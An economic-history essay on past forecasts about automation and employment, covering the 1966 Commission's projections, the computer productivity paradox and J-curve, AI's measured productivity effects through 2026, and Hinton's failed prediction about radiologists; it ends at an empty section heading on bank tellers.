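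For single occupations the errors were much larger. Rosenthal reports that the Bureau could compare only 76 of the 162 occupations, because the census had changed its categories. Its projections for these missed actual employment by 20.8 percent on average. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 64 of the 76, and in 11 of the other 12 it had projected growth but the occupation shrank. A forecast that is accurate for the whole economy may therefore still mislead someone choosing a trade. The Bureau's projections for 1980 were slightly less accurate than those for 1975, according to Carey and Kasunic (1982).

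Rosenthal also quotes a caveat from the original publication that the projections were for a year around 1975 in which the Bureau's assumptions about the economy held, not necessarily for 1975 itself. This is a reasonable way to avoid being judged by one bad year, but the Bureau had assumed 3 percent unemployment, and the lowest annual rate between 1973 and 1977 was 4.9 percent. Read literally, the projections applied to none of those years, so they could not have been wrong.

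### A good total from several errors

The employment total was nearly right, although most of the assumptions behind it were wrong. The projected 88.7 million people at work and 3 percent unemployment implied a labour force of about 91.4 million. The actual labour force was about 93 million, even excluding 14- and 15-year-olds. The Bureau had underestimated both how many people would want work and how many of them would be unemployed, and these errors partly offset each other. *An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment* (Tschetter, 1984) found the same two errors offsetting each other in the projections for 1980.

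Nearly all of the missing workers were women. Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force*, examined a projection that the Bureau had published in 1965, while the Commission was meeting. It projected that 40.3 percent of women aged 25 to 34 would be in the labour force in 1980, but the actual figure was 65.3 percent. For men as a whole, the projection was too high. The analysts had treated work and raising children as incompatible. They did not foresee how far birth rates would fall, or that having children would keep fewer women out of work than before. Fullerton doubted that anyone in 1965 would have believed a projected rise of more than 25 points, which seems a fair excuse for the Bureau. The omission made the Commission's task look easier than it was, because the economy had to provide jobs for many more people, which it largely did.

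The other large error was about productivity. The Commission expected output per hour in the whole economy, including government, to keep growing at about 2.8 percent a year, perhaps accelerating moderately in the longer run. In an introduction that was not part of the official report, its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that growth of about 3 percent in the private economy might continue and "may even accelerate in the decade ahead". The expectation held up fairly well for a few years, but after 1973 productivity growth in businesses outside farming fell to little more than 1 percent a year, for reasons that economists still dispute. Neither the Commission nor the Ad Hoc Committee, which had disagreed about how to cope with rapid productivity growth, had prepared for slow growth.

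The slowdown in productivity also explains why employment grew almost as projected. The Commission had calculated that, with the labour force growing by 1.9 percent a year, output would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1965 and 1975 it grew by roughly 3 percent a year. That would have left far more people without work if productivity had risen as expected, but productivity rose more slowly, so each extra unit of output required more labour. The slower growth also left the country poorer than the Commission had expected.

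### Where the losses fell

The Commission looked beyond national totals and was more careful than its slogan suggests. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point during the year. State unemployment rates ranged from 2.9 to 7.9 percent. The members thought the worst cases arose when many people with narrow skills lost their jobs in a place with no other work, with coal miners as the main example. In his introduction, Bowen writes that coal mining jobs fell 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, and he calls Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope".

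Farming was a larger case. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, because productivity rose by 5.7 percent a year and output by only 1.4 percent. Work still existed elsewhere, but the Commission wrote that too many of those who left farming had poor schooling, faced racial discrimination, and had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

The commission warned that if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate, because the occupations open to them were growing slowly. If they moved into better jobs at the recent pace, their rate would still be about two and a half times the national rate. The actual rate in 1975 was almost 14 percent, or about 1.6 times the national rate, a lower ratio than in either scenario. But the second scenario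 implied a nonwhite rate of only 7.5 percent, because it assumed national unemployment of 3 percent. Far more nonwhite workers were unemployed than that, mainly because national unemployment was much higher than assumed.

The better ratio may mean that people acted on this warning. But Congress had outlawed employment discrimination in 1964, before the Commission first met, so its report can't account for much of the difference. The Commission made no comparable projection for particular towns or regions, so its concern about places like Appalachia can't be scored in the same way.

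### Could the Commission have been wrong?

Three union leaders on the Commission, Joseph Beirne, Albert Hayes and Walter Reuther, signed the report but added a complaint that it lacked "the tone of urgency" its subject required. Anna Rosenberg Hoffman and the civil rights leader Whitney Young joined them. The five agreed with most of the analysis and recommendations. They thought the remaining obstacles were political, because the country acted quickly when it faced a military threat and slowly when its own people were in need. Two other members, Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, complained that the report gave technology too little credit.

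The union leaders had found a weak point in the forecast, which depended on the government doing its part and assumed that it would. If unemployment did creep up, the Commission's members wrote, it would be "the fault of public policy" and not of technological change. They urged the government to reduce unemployment to 3.5 percent by the start of 1967, but that took about two years longer. The rate rose again after 1969, and Tschetter notes that it did not return to its 1973 level even during the growth of 1975 to 1979.

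A rise in unemployment alone could not have proved the Commission wrong. According to the formula, unemployment rises only when output grows too slowly for the other terms, so any increase can be blamed on weak demand. If machines had pushed productivity growth to 8 percent a year, output would have had to grow by more than 9 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising, and by the Commission's reasoning, the government would have been at fault for any shortfall.

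If the expansion of 1965 had left the least educated behind, it would have cast doubt on the Commission's claim that demand mattered more than skills. The claim that technology was not to blame was tested in the 1970s. If automation had caused the high unemployment of those years, productivity should have been rising unusually fast, but its growth had slowed sharply. On this point the Commission was right and the Ad Hoc Committee was wrong. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) concludes that the claim that technology eliminates "jobs, not work" proved true for the 1960s, while economists still dispute whether it will remain true, as they now do about AI.

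The claim that policy would be at fault is harder to defend. It makes sense only if a government could have prevented the unemployment without doing too much harm, chiefly through inflation. Consumer prices rose by 1.6 percent in 1965 and by 5.5 percent in 1969, when unemployment finally averaged 3.5 percent. In 1975, after a jump in oil prices, inflation was about 9 percent and unemployment 8.5 percent. More spending might have created jobs for a while, but if Lucas was right, the gain would have faded as people came to expect higher prices. The members had foreseen the conflict between low unemployment and stable prices. They wrote that unnecessary unemployment was a very costly way to control inflation, and they hoped that training would ease the shortages of skilled workers that push prices up. But they never said how much inflation they would accept. If they had forecast 3 percent unemployment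 in 1975 with, say, 3 percent inflation, the forecast could have been tested and would have been wrong.

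## Computers and the missing productivity growth

Both sides of the 1960s automation debate expected productivity to keep growing fast. American firms kept buying computers for the next three decades, but for most of that time output per hour grew more slowly than before.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, businesses outside farming (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | about 2.8 |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5 |
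| 1995–2004 | 2.8 |
| 2005–2016 | 1.3 |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |

The figures for 1995 to 2016 come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), and the last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average since 1947 is also 2.1 percent, so growth in the 2020s looks fast only compared with the previous decade.

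The forecast that computers would soon raise productivity growth failed for more than twenty years. *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) recalls that by the 1980s many observers had concluded that companies were not getting their money's worth from computers. Robert Solow, who had sat on the 1966 Commission, wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox.

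Solow described the statistics correctly, but they didn't show that computers would never matter much. Paul Krugman drew that kind of conclusion about the internet in 1998, when he predicted that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's" (quoted in Smith 2026, *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*). Productivity growth had already nearly doubled by then. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, put the increase in annual growth between the two halves of the decade at about one percentage point, and attributed two-thirds of it to the use of information technology and to efficiency gains in making computers.

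Optimists then decided that the fast growth would last. Left Business Observer's *Where's the payoff?* (1997) describes a fashionable "New Paradigm", whose followers thought technology had put the economy on a "permanently higher productivity path". Some observers even expected computers to end the business cycle, according to *Computers and Productivity in the Information Economy*. Productivity growth did stay high for another seven years, but the forecast that it would be permanent was wrong, because growth more than halved after 2004. It also fell in 28 of the 29 other countries for which Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had data, and there is good evidence that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis.

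### A small share of the capital stock

Oliner and Sichel thought in 1994 that the Solow paradox was no puzzle, and that people had simply expected too much. They used growth accounting, a method that Solow himself had pioneered in 1957. It splits the growth of output into the contributions of each kind of capital, of labour, and of a remainder called multifactor productivity, which covers everything that more capital and labour can't explain. For computers,

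contribution to output growth = computers' share of total income × growth rate of the stock of computers.

Oliner and Sichel used computers' share of income to estimate how much output rises when firms have one percent more computers. This share can't be observed directly, so they estimated it by multiplying the value of the computers in use by the gross return the computers must earn, then dividing by total income. For personal computers in 1997, they put the gross return at 68 percent a year, made up of about 4 percent for the ordinary net return, 30 percent for depreciation and 34 percent for the fall in computer prices. A firm with $1,000 worth of PCs therefore had to earn $680 a year from them, including $640 just to cover their loss of value.

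If all the computers in use are worth 1.5 percent of a year's income and earn a 68 percent return, their share of income is about 1 percent. If firms enlarge the stock by 25 percent a year, which is very fast, computers add 0.01 × 25, or a quarter of a percentage point, to annual growth. Oliner and Sichel estimated about the same contribution from computer hardware in both 1974–1990 and 1991–1995, when business output grew by around 3 percent a year. Software added another 0.1 points in the earlier period and nearly a quarter of a point in the later one, and communication equipment added about 0.1 points in both.

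If computers' share of income rises from 1 percent to 2, the same 25 percent growth in the stock of computers adds half a percentage point to output growth. Something like this happened after 1995. Real business investment in computers more than quadrupled in four years, and the stock became large enough to add noticeably to growth. The optimists had been right about the mechanism, but they had looked at how fast firms were buying computers and overlooked how few firms had.

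This explains why the boost was small, but not why productivity growth fell after 1973. Oliner and Sichel admit that their method puts most of that fall into the remainder and doesn't identify the cause. It also assumes that a dollar invested in computers earns the same net return as a dollar invested in anything else. The method therefore shows how much computers would have added if they earned that return, but not whether they earned it. Forecasters in 1966 had little chance of foreseeing the slowdown, but by the 1980s anyone could have worked out that the stock of computers was too small to offset it.

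### Electric motors and the reorganisation of firms

The economic historian Paul David offered another explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electricity did not show up in the productivity figures of 1900, just as Solow said computers did not show up in those of his own time.

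The design of existing factories delayed the gains from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners arranged their machines around the shafts. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the building to suit the flow of work. As Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee, electricity made this new kind of factory possible only for manufacturers willing to redesign. For many, the change wasn't worth the cost until an old building wore out.

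David's comparison implied a forecast that computers would raise productivity after a long delay. The forecast did well, since growth picked up five years later. But David gave no date, which made it much easier to be right, and his comparison can't supply one. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, and American growth sped up in about 1915, 34 years later. Counting 34 years from the first commercial computers of 1951 gives 1985, when productivity growth was slow. Counting from the first microprocessor of 1971 gives 2005, just as productivity growth was slowing again. It would still be unfair to hold David to a year, because in *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of the paper, he asked readers to keep a long time frame in mind and stressed that how such a transition unfolds depends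 on circumstances.

Evidence from individual companies supports the idea that the gains come late. In *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied about 600 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. They found that computers contributed to productivity growth even over a single year. In the version published in 2003, the contribution was up to five times as large over five to seven years. They attributed the delay to firms' need to invest in *complements* as well, which are things that become more valuable when computers get cheaper, such as new procedures and trained staff. The figures don't prove that reorganisation caused the whole difference, because well-run firms may have been both quicker to computerise and better at growing. Even so, they show that the Solow paradox was weaker inside firms than in the national statistics, even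 in the slow years.

Mismeasurement is another possible explanation for the missing growth, but Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite four studies, with different methods and data, which all found that it was not the main reason for the slowdown after 2004. The research organisation RAND explains how statistics can understate productivity growth. If a new phone costs more than the old one but also does more, and statisticians miss the improvement, they record extra output as inflation. Free services such as search engines hardly count at all. But such errors existed in earlier periods too, so they can explain a slowdown only if they grew.

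### Why the boom ended

In 2000, at the height of the boom, the economist Robert Gordon argued that computers and the internet did not measure up to the great inventions of the past, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. He found that the productivity revival was concentrated in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, which made up about 12 percent of the economy. In the other 88 percent, he found almost no revival after adjusting for the business cycle.

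Part of this soon looked wrong. Productivity kept growing quickly through the recession of 2001, when a merely cyclical gain should have disappeared, and shops and wholesalers contributed a good deal to the growth. The gains David predicted had arrived, but Gordon was right to doubt that they would last. He later called the years from 1995 to 2004 a one-off aberration, which fits the next decade much better than anything the New Paradigm's followers wrote.

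The two views fit together because a technology can raise the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose reorganising around computers gives a firm a one-time productivity gain of 15 percent. If firms across the economy do this over ten years, productivity growth is about 1.4 percentage points a year higher for those ten years and then falls back. Baily, Byrne and colleagues make the same point about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). They expect it to raise the level of productivity, but its effect on growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches the higher level.

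### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed David's account of the delay into a theory of how statistics mismeasure productivity. They call it the productivity J-curve because measured productivity first dips and then climbs.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around a new technology. It now makes 90 units, so measured output per worker falls by 10 percent. If the ten had built an office block, national accountants would have counted it as output, but they don't count new procedures. The next year everyone returns to normal work and, using the new procedures, makes 110 units in total. Measured output per worker rises 22 percent from the previous year, although the firm makes only 10 percent more than it did at the start.

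There is a second error in the later years. The new procedures are a kind of capital, because the firm invested in them and uses them to make its goods. The accounts also leave them out of the firm's inputs, so total factor productivity (another name for multifactor productivity) is overstated. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, writes that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade and the accumulated error could exceed 10 percent.

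The history is at least compatible with this. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity figures. With electric motors and combustion engines, productivity grew less than 1.5 percent a year for about 25 years, then twice as fast for a decade. With computers, growth was slow for 25 years and then fast for ten.

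Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used stock prices to measure the hidden investment. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and equipment are worth, the difference may reflect procedures and skills that the accounts omit. They estimated that unmeasured investment in AI was 0.55 percent of US output in 2017. But if investors overpay for AI companies, as they would in a bubble, the estimate will include investment that nobody made.

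Even if the estimate is right, it is far too small to explain the slow growth of the preceding years. Output per hour grew 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016 instead of 2.8 percent, which left it about 16 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Hidden investment in AI could account for about a thirtieth of that shortfall.

### What could refute the J-curve

Syverson points out that if productivity growth stayed slow even with AI in wide use, this would not show that AI has no effect, since the gains might be unmeasured or still to come. This follows from the theory, but it means that the most obvious evidence against the theory doesn't count. For the first decade or two, it can be impossible to tell whether a technology will raise productivity late or not at all. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues' examples of false hopes include nuclear power, which never became too cheap to meter,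 and fusion power, which people have expected in twenty years' time for about sixty years.

The theory does make claims that could prove false, however. Firms have to spend working hours on training and reorganisation, and a survey could count them. If they take up only 0.5 percent of all hours, they can't account for a hidden 5 percent gain in productivity. Under the theory, the firms and industries that adopt a technology first should also see productivity dip first and recover first. The theory passed a roughly similar test in the firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied. If the heaviest users of AI in 2025 are no more productive by 2035 than similar firms that waited, the J-curve will be a poor explanation for AI's missing productivity gains.

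*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes the terms of Brynjolfsson's public bet with Gordon. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in US businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.1 percent a year so far, so roughly 1.2 percent a year for the rest of the decade would be enough, and he will probably win. But the bet is only about how fast productivity grows, so he could win even if AI contributed little.

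### AI in the productivity figures of 2026

People who use AI for a particular task often get faster at it. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. But when Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), more than 80 percent said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

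The two results are compatible, for the same reason that computers made so little difference in 1985. If AI makes people 25 percent faster at tasks that take up 5 percent of working hours, it saves a fifth of that time, or 1 percent of the total. Spread over three years, that saving adds a third of a point to annual growth, which is hard to see in figures that vary by several points from quarter to quarter.

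Productivity has been growing faster. Syverson puts growth at 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and 2.2 percent since mid-2022. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson said that growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, mostly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. Imas, who had not seen AI's effect in the national data before, changed his mind after this revision (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

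Later figures have been less exciting. The estimate that had gone up to 2.2 percent is now back to 2.1. Productivity in the business sector as a whole grew by 2.2 percent in 2025, down from 3.0 percent in 2024, and then at annual rates of only 0.6 and 1.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026. Outside farming, the rate for the third quarter was a strong 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the full year to that quarter was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

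It is hard to credit AI with all of this increase, because productivity growth picked up while investment in AI was still small and before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent increase mostly has older causes and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

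*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a different cause. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let their workforce shrink relative to output, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Annual growth in labour input is about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–2019, while output growth has hardly changed. From 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output grew about 5 percent a year, up from a norm of 3. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most, and none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries made the largest cuts.

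This is good evidence about the years up to 2024, when the industry productivity data end, but AI systems and their use have changed a great deal since. CSIS also overstates its case a little by describing hours as falling. Official figures for the business sector show them flat in 2024 and up 0.3 percent in 2025. Syverson's comparison of industries, which runs through 2025, provides slightly more evidence that AI has contributed to productivity growth. Industries that use AI more had a larger pickup in their contribution to that growth, though the link is weak enough that it could be chance. The link more than doubles when retailing, which uses little AI and has done very well, is left out, but Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis ran into a similar problem in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic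 Accounts*. The estimated effect of AI on productivity is positive in its main model, but less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

Total factor productivity looks worse than output per hour. Adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and equipment, it grew by only 0.07 percent over the year to early 2026, according to CSIS. But Fortune (2026) reports that output per hour also grew faster than total factor productivity from about 1996, early in a boom that turned out to be real.

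Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, is fairly optimistic about AI, but in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock market boom. This increase comes from extra spending and would have been the same if the data centres had produced nothing useful. In July he guessed that AI had added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, according to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Productivity grew 2.1 percent a year instead of 1.5 for six and a half years, which adds up to about 4 extra points, so if he is right, AI explains about an eighth of the improvement.

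Furman also described what a J-curve might look like among firms. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, most have hardly started, and perhaps 10 percent already get large gains. He expects national productivity growth to reach about 2.5 percent a year, well short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that he saw no AI miracle, because by his calculation total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

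In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the official budget forecasts for Congress, included some expected gain from AI in its productivity projections for the first time. CSIS calculates that if the recent acceleration in productivity growth proves temporary, federal borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecast.

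## Radiologists and bank tellers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, made a forecast about a single occupation and gave two dates. That makes it much easier to check than most forecasts about computers and productivity, which had no date. According to Data Skeptic, he was speaking at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. In the fullest transcription, from MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near?*, he went on to say, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious that within 5 years deep learning is going to do better", because the software would get much more experience than a doctor. He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty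 of radiologists already."

The economist Joshua Gans was there and found the argument compelling at the time. He now distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, patients and regulators would respond.

### Can AI read scans better than radiologists?

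By 2021, when Hinton's five years ended, AI outperformed radiologists only at narrow tasks. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that CheXNet, a 2017 model, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most radiology models answer one question about one kind of scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans. Accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital.

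The ten-year date is a closer call. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, first published in September 2025, tested general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83 percent right, trainees 45 percent, and the best model, GPT-5, only 30 percent. Within three months Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51 percent (CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). In 2026 the same Indian laboratory tested 16 models on a second version with 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the most accurate model nearly matched the radiologists. The radiologists still led clearly, by 988.7 points to 758, on a score that penalises confident mistakes. Accuracy is rising so fast that even this gap may already have closed.

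Specialised models are also becoming broader. *RADAR* describes one, trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans, that covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures. Hinton's claim about performance was therefore wrong for 2021, but by 2026 it was right about some kinds of scan and nearly right about others.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' workload comes from breast cancer screening, where an older kind of software had failed. By 2010 American clinics used the older software on about 74 percent of mammograms (breast X-rays). But Mousa cites a study of 43 clinics in which the seven that adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies than before and found no more cancer.

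Newer software did much better in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI's estimate of each woman's risk determined whether one radiologist or two read her mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it. The published figures imply 338 out of 420 cancers with AI and 262 out of 355 without. These totals include cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, mostly before the next round. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a clear result.

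Interim results from the first 80,033 women had already shown a 44 percent cut in reading workload, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Each mammogram was read about 1.1 times on average instead of twice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also discusses these interim results.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the saving in work. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed after a clear result, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed during the follow-up period. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show that AI alone reads mammograms better than radiologists do.

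Screening is an almost pure case of the direct effect on jobs. Sweden regularly invites all women aged 40 to 74, so cheaper reading doesn't lead to many more mammograms. Radiologists there still have plenty to do because there is a shortage of them. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to eliminate.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

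Hinton's advice was wrong whichever of his two dates is used. The number of American radiologists has grown, and so have their pay and the number of training places.

| US radiologists | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Practising | about 34,200 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Practising, per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| Enrolled with Medicare | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) |
| Average pay | about $351,000 (2015) | $520,000 (2025) |
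| Training places offered | about 1,410 (2025) | 1,478 (2026) |

The first two rows come from Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. The count for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, comes from Imaging Technology News (2024), and the pay data come from Mousa. The training places, which include those for image-guided procedures, come from Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026).

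The boom is smaller than it looks from these figures. The number of radiologists per capita hardly changed between 2010 and 2022, even though training places rose by a third (AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*). Average pay rose only about 9 percent in real terms from 2015 to 2025, because consumer prices rose by roughly 36 percent, although Fortune gives a higher figure for 2025 pay, $571,000. The Mayo Clinic, whose radiology staff has grown by 55 percent since 2016 (Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*), is far from typical. Radiologists are still in short supply, however. Mousa reports that vacancy rates were at record highs in 2025, and fewer people applied for training in 2026, while the number of places rose.

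Following the advice would have made this shortage much worse. Radiology training takes about five years after medical school, so if programmes had stopped taking people in 2017, new radiologists would have stopped qualifying around 2022. With more than 1,000 places lost each year, the country would now have at least 5,000 fewer radiologists, or about 13 percent of the 2022 workforce. Programmes added places instead, so Hinton can't say that people heeded his warning.

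In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He went further in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), calling his forecast "a bad prediction". He said health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when radiologists read them faster and more cheaply. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he doesn't know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists. He no longer gives a date, so it is hard to see what could prove this version of his forecast wrong.

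He could have known better in 2016, because evidence for both of his explanations already existed. For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors looked into what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing which image to take and overriding the software.

### Which offsets will last?

Radiologists are still busy partly because AI cannot yet do most of their reading. Gans compares them to the canary in a coal mine and takes some comfort for other workers from its survival. But radiologists' continued employment is little evidence of how they would cope with AI that could do most of their reading. The offsets will matter more as AI gets better at it.

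In a 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the time spent on images, a radiologist would save 18 percent of the working day and could handle 22 percent more cases (1 ÷ 0.82). If AI did all the interpreting, a radiologist could handle 56 percent more (1 ÷ 0.64). The other tasks therefore limit the loss of jobs, but hospitals will still need fewer radiologists unless the number of cases rises by as much.

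This protection should last for radiologists who treat patients, but many don't. The share who do no image-guided procedures rose from a third in 2008 to a half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Some of those who do none spend a lot of time advising other doctors, but others may have jobs much like that of Hinton's former student.

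More scans could make up the difference, as they did when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year, the change raised radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT. At hospitals that went digital, the median wait for an X-ray report on patients sent home from the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent from 2000 to 2008.

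Faster reading can't explain all of that increase. Scanners improved too, and emergency doctors order scans to save time and reduce their legal risk, as Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports. Extra scans that doctors would have ordered anyway are not an adjustment to faster reading, though they keep radiologists employed.

This can continue only if the number of scans keeps rising. Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage* reports a projection that imaging will grow by 17 to 27 percent by 2055 if people in each demographic group keep getting scans at today's rates. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* projects that the number of radiologists will grow by 26 percent if training places stay at their 2024 level. If AI also halved reading time, each person would need roughly 20 to 30 percent more scans to keep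 all these radiologists as busy as they are now. Scan rates could well rise that much, given what happened after 2000, but more scans would require enough technologists to operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than expected for its size. Growth in scanning may sustain demand for radiologists for decades if AI remains an assistant, but this effect could end quickly if AI reads scans without them.

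Regulation, liability and payment rules slow that change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of assistive software show only that it matches products already on sale. Software that works without a doctor must also detect and reject any scan it can't handle, and a retrained model needs new approval. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings a doctor has signed, and one has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers have a real reason to be cautious, because a single software fault can harm many patients.

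These are delays, because the people who made the rules can change them. The FDA has already cleared IDx-DR to check photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor. Its maker covers the clinic's losses if the software makes a mistake in approved use. Someone will always have to pay for errors, but it doesn't have to be a radiologist or their insurer. Payment rules can even speed up adoption. Medicare began paying $7 extra per screening for the older mammogram software in 2001 and didn't stop paying extra until 2018, long after it had become clear that the software didn't help.

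AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now. Hu (2026), a trainee radiologist who has also worked as an AI engineer, points out that this would depend on regulators' approval. He expects doctors to remain pivotal "for the next 10-20 years", a period shorter than most radiologists' careers.

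The case for keeping a doctor in charge also depends on doctors catching the software's mistakes. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that even software that is more reliable on average will make errors a person would not. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice such errors. This is a good reason to keep training radiologists, but people are often poor at checking machines. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists who used the older mammogram software found barely half of the cancers, while a group without it found 68 percent. Many seemed to take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. If doctors mostly defer to better software too, requiring their signatures will add cost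 without much safety, and hospitals will have a strong argument for changing the rules.

### How the bank tellers' offset ran out

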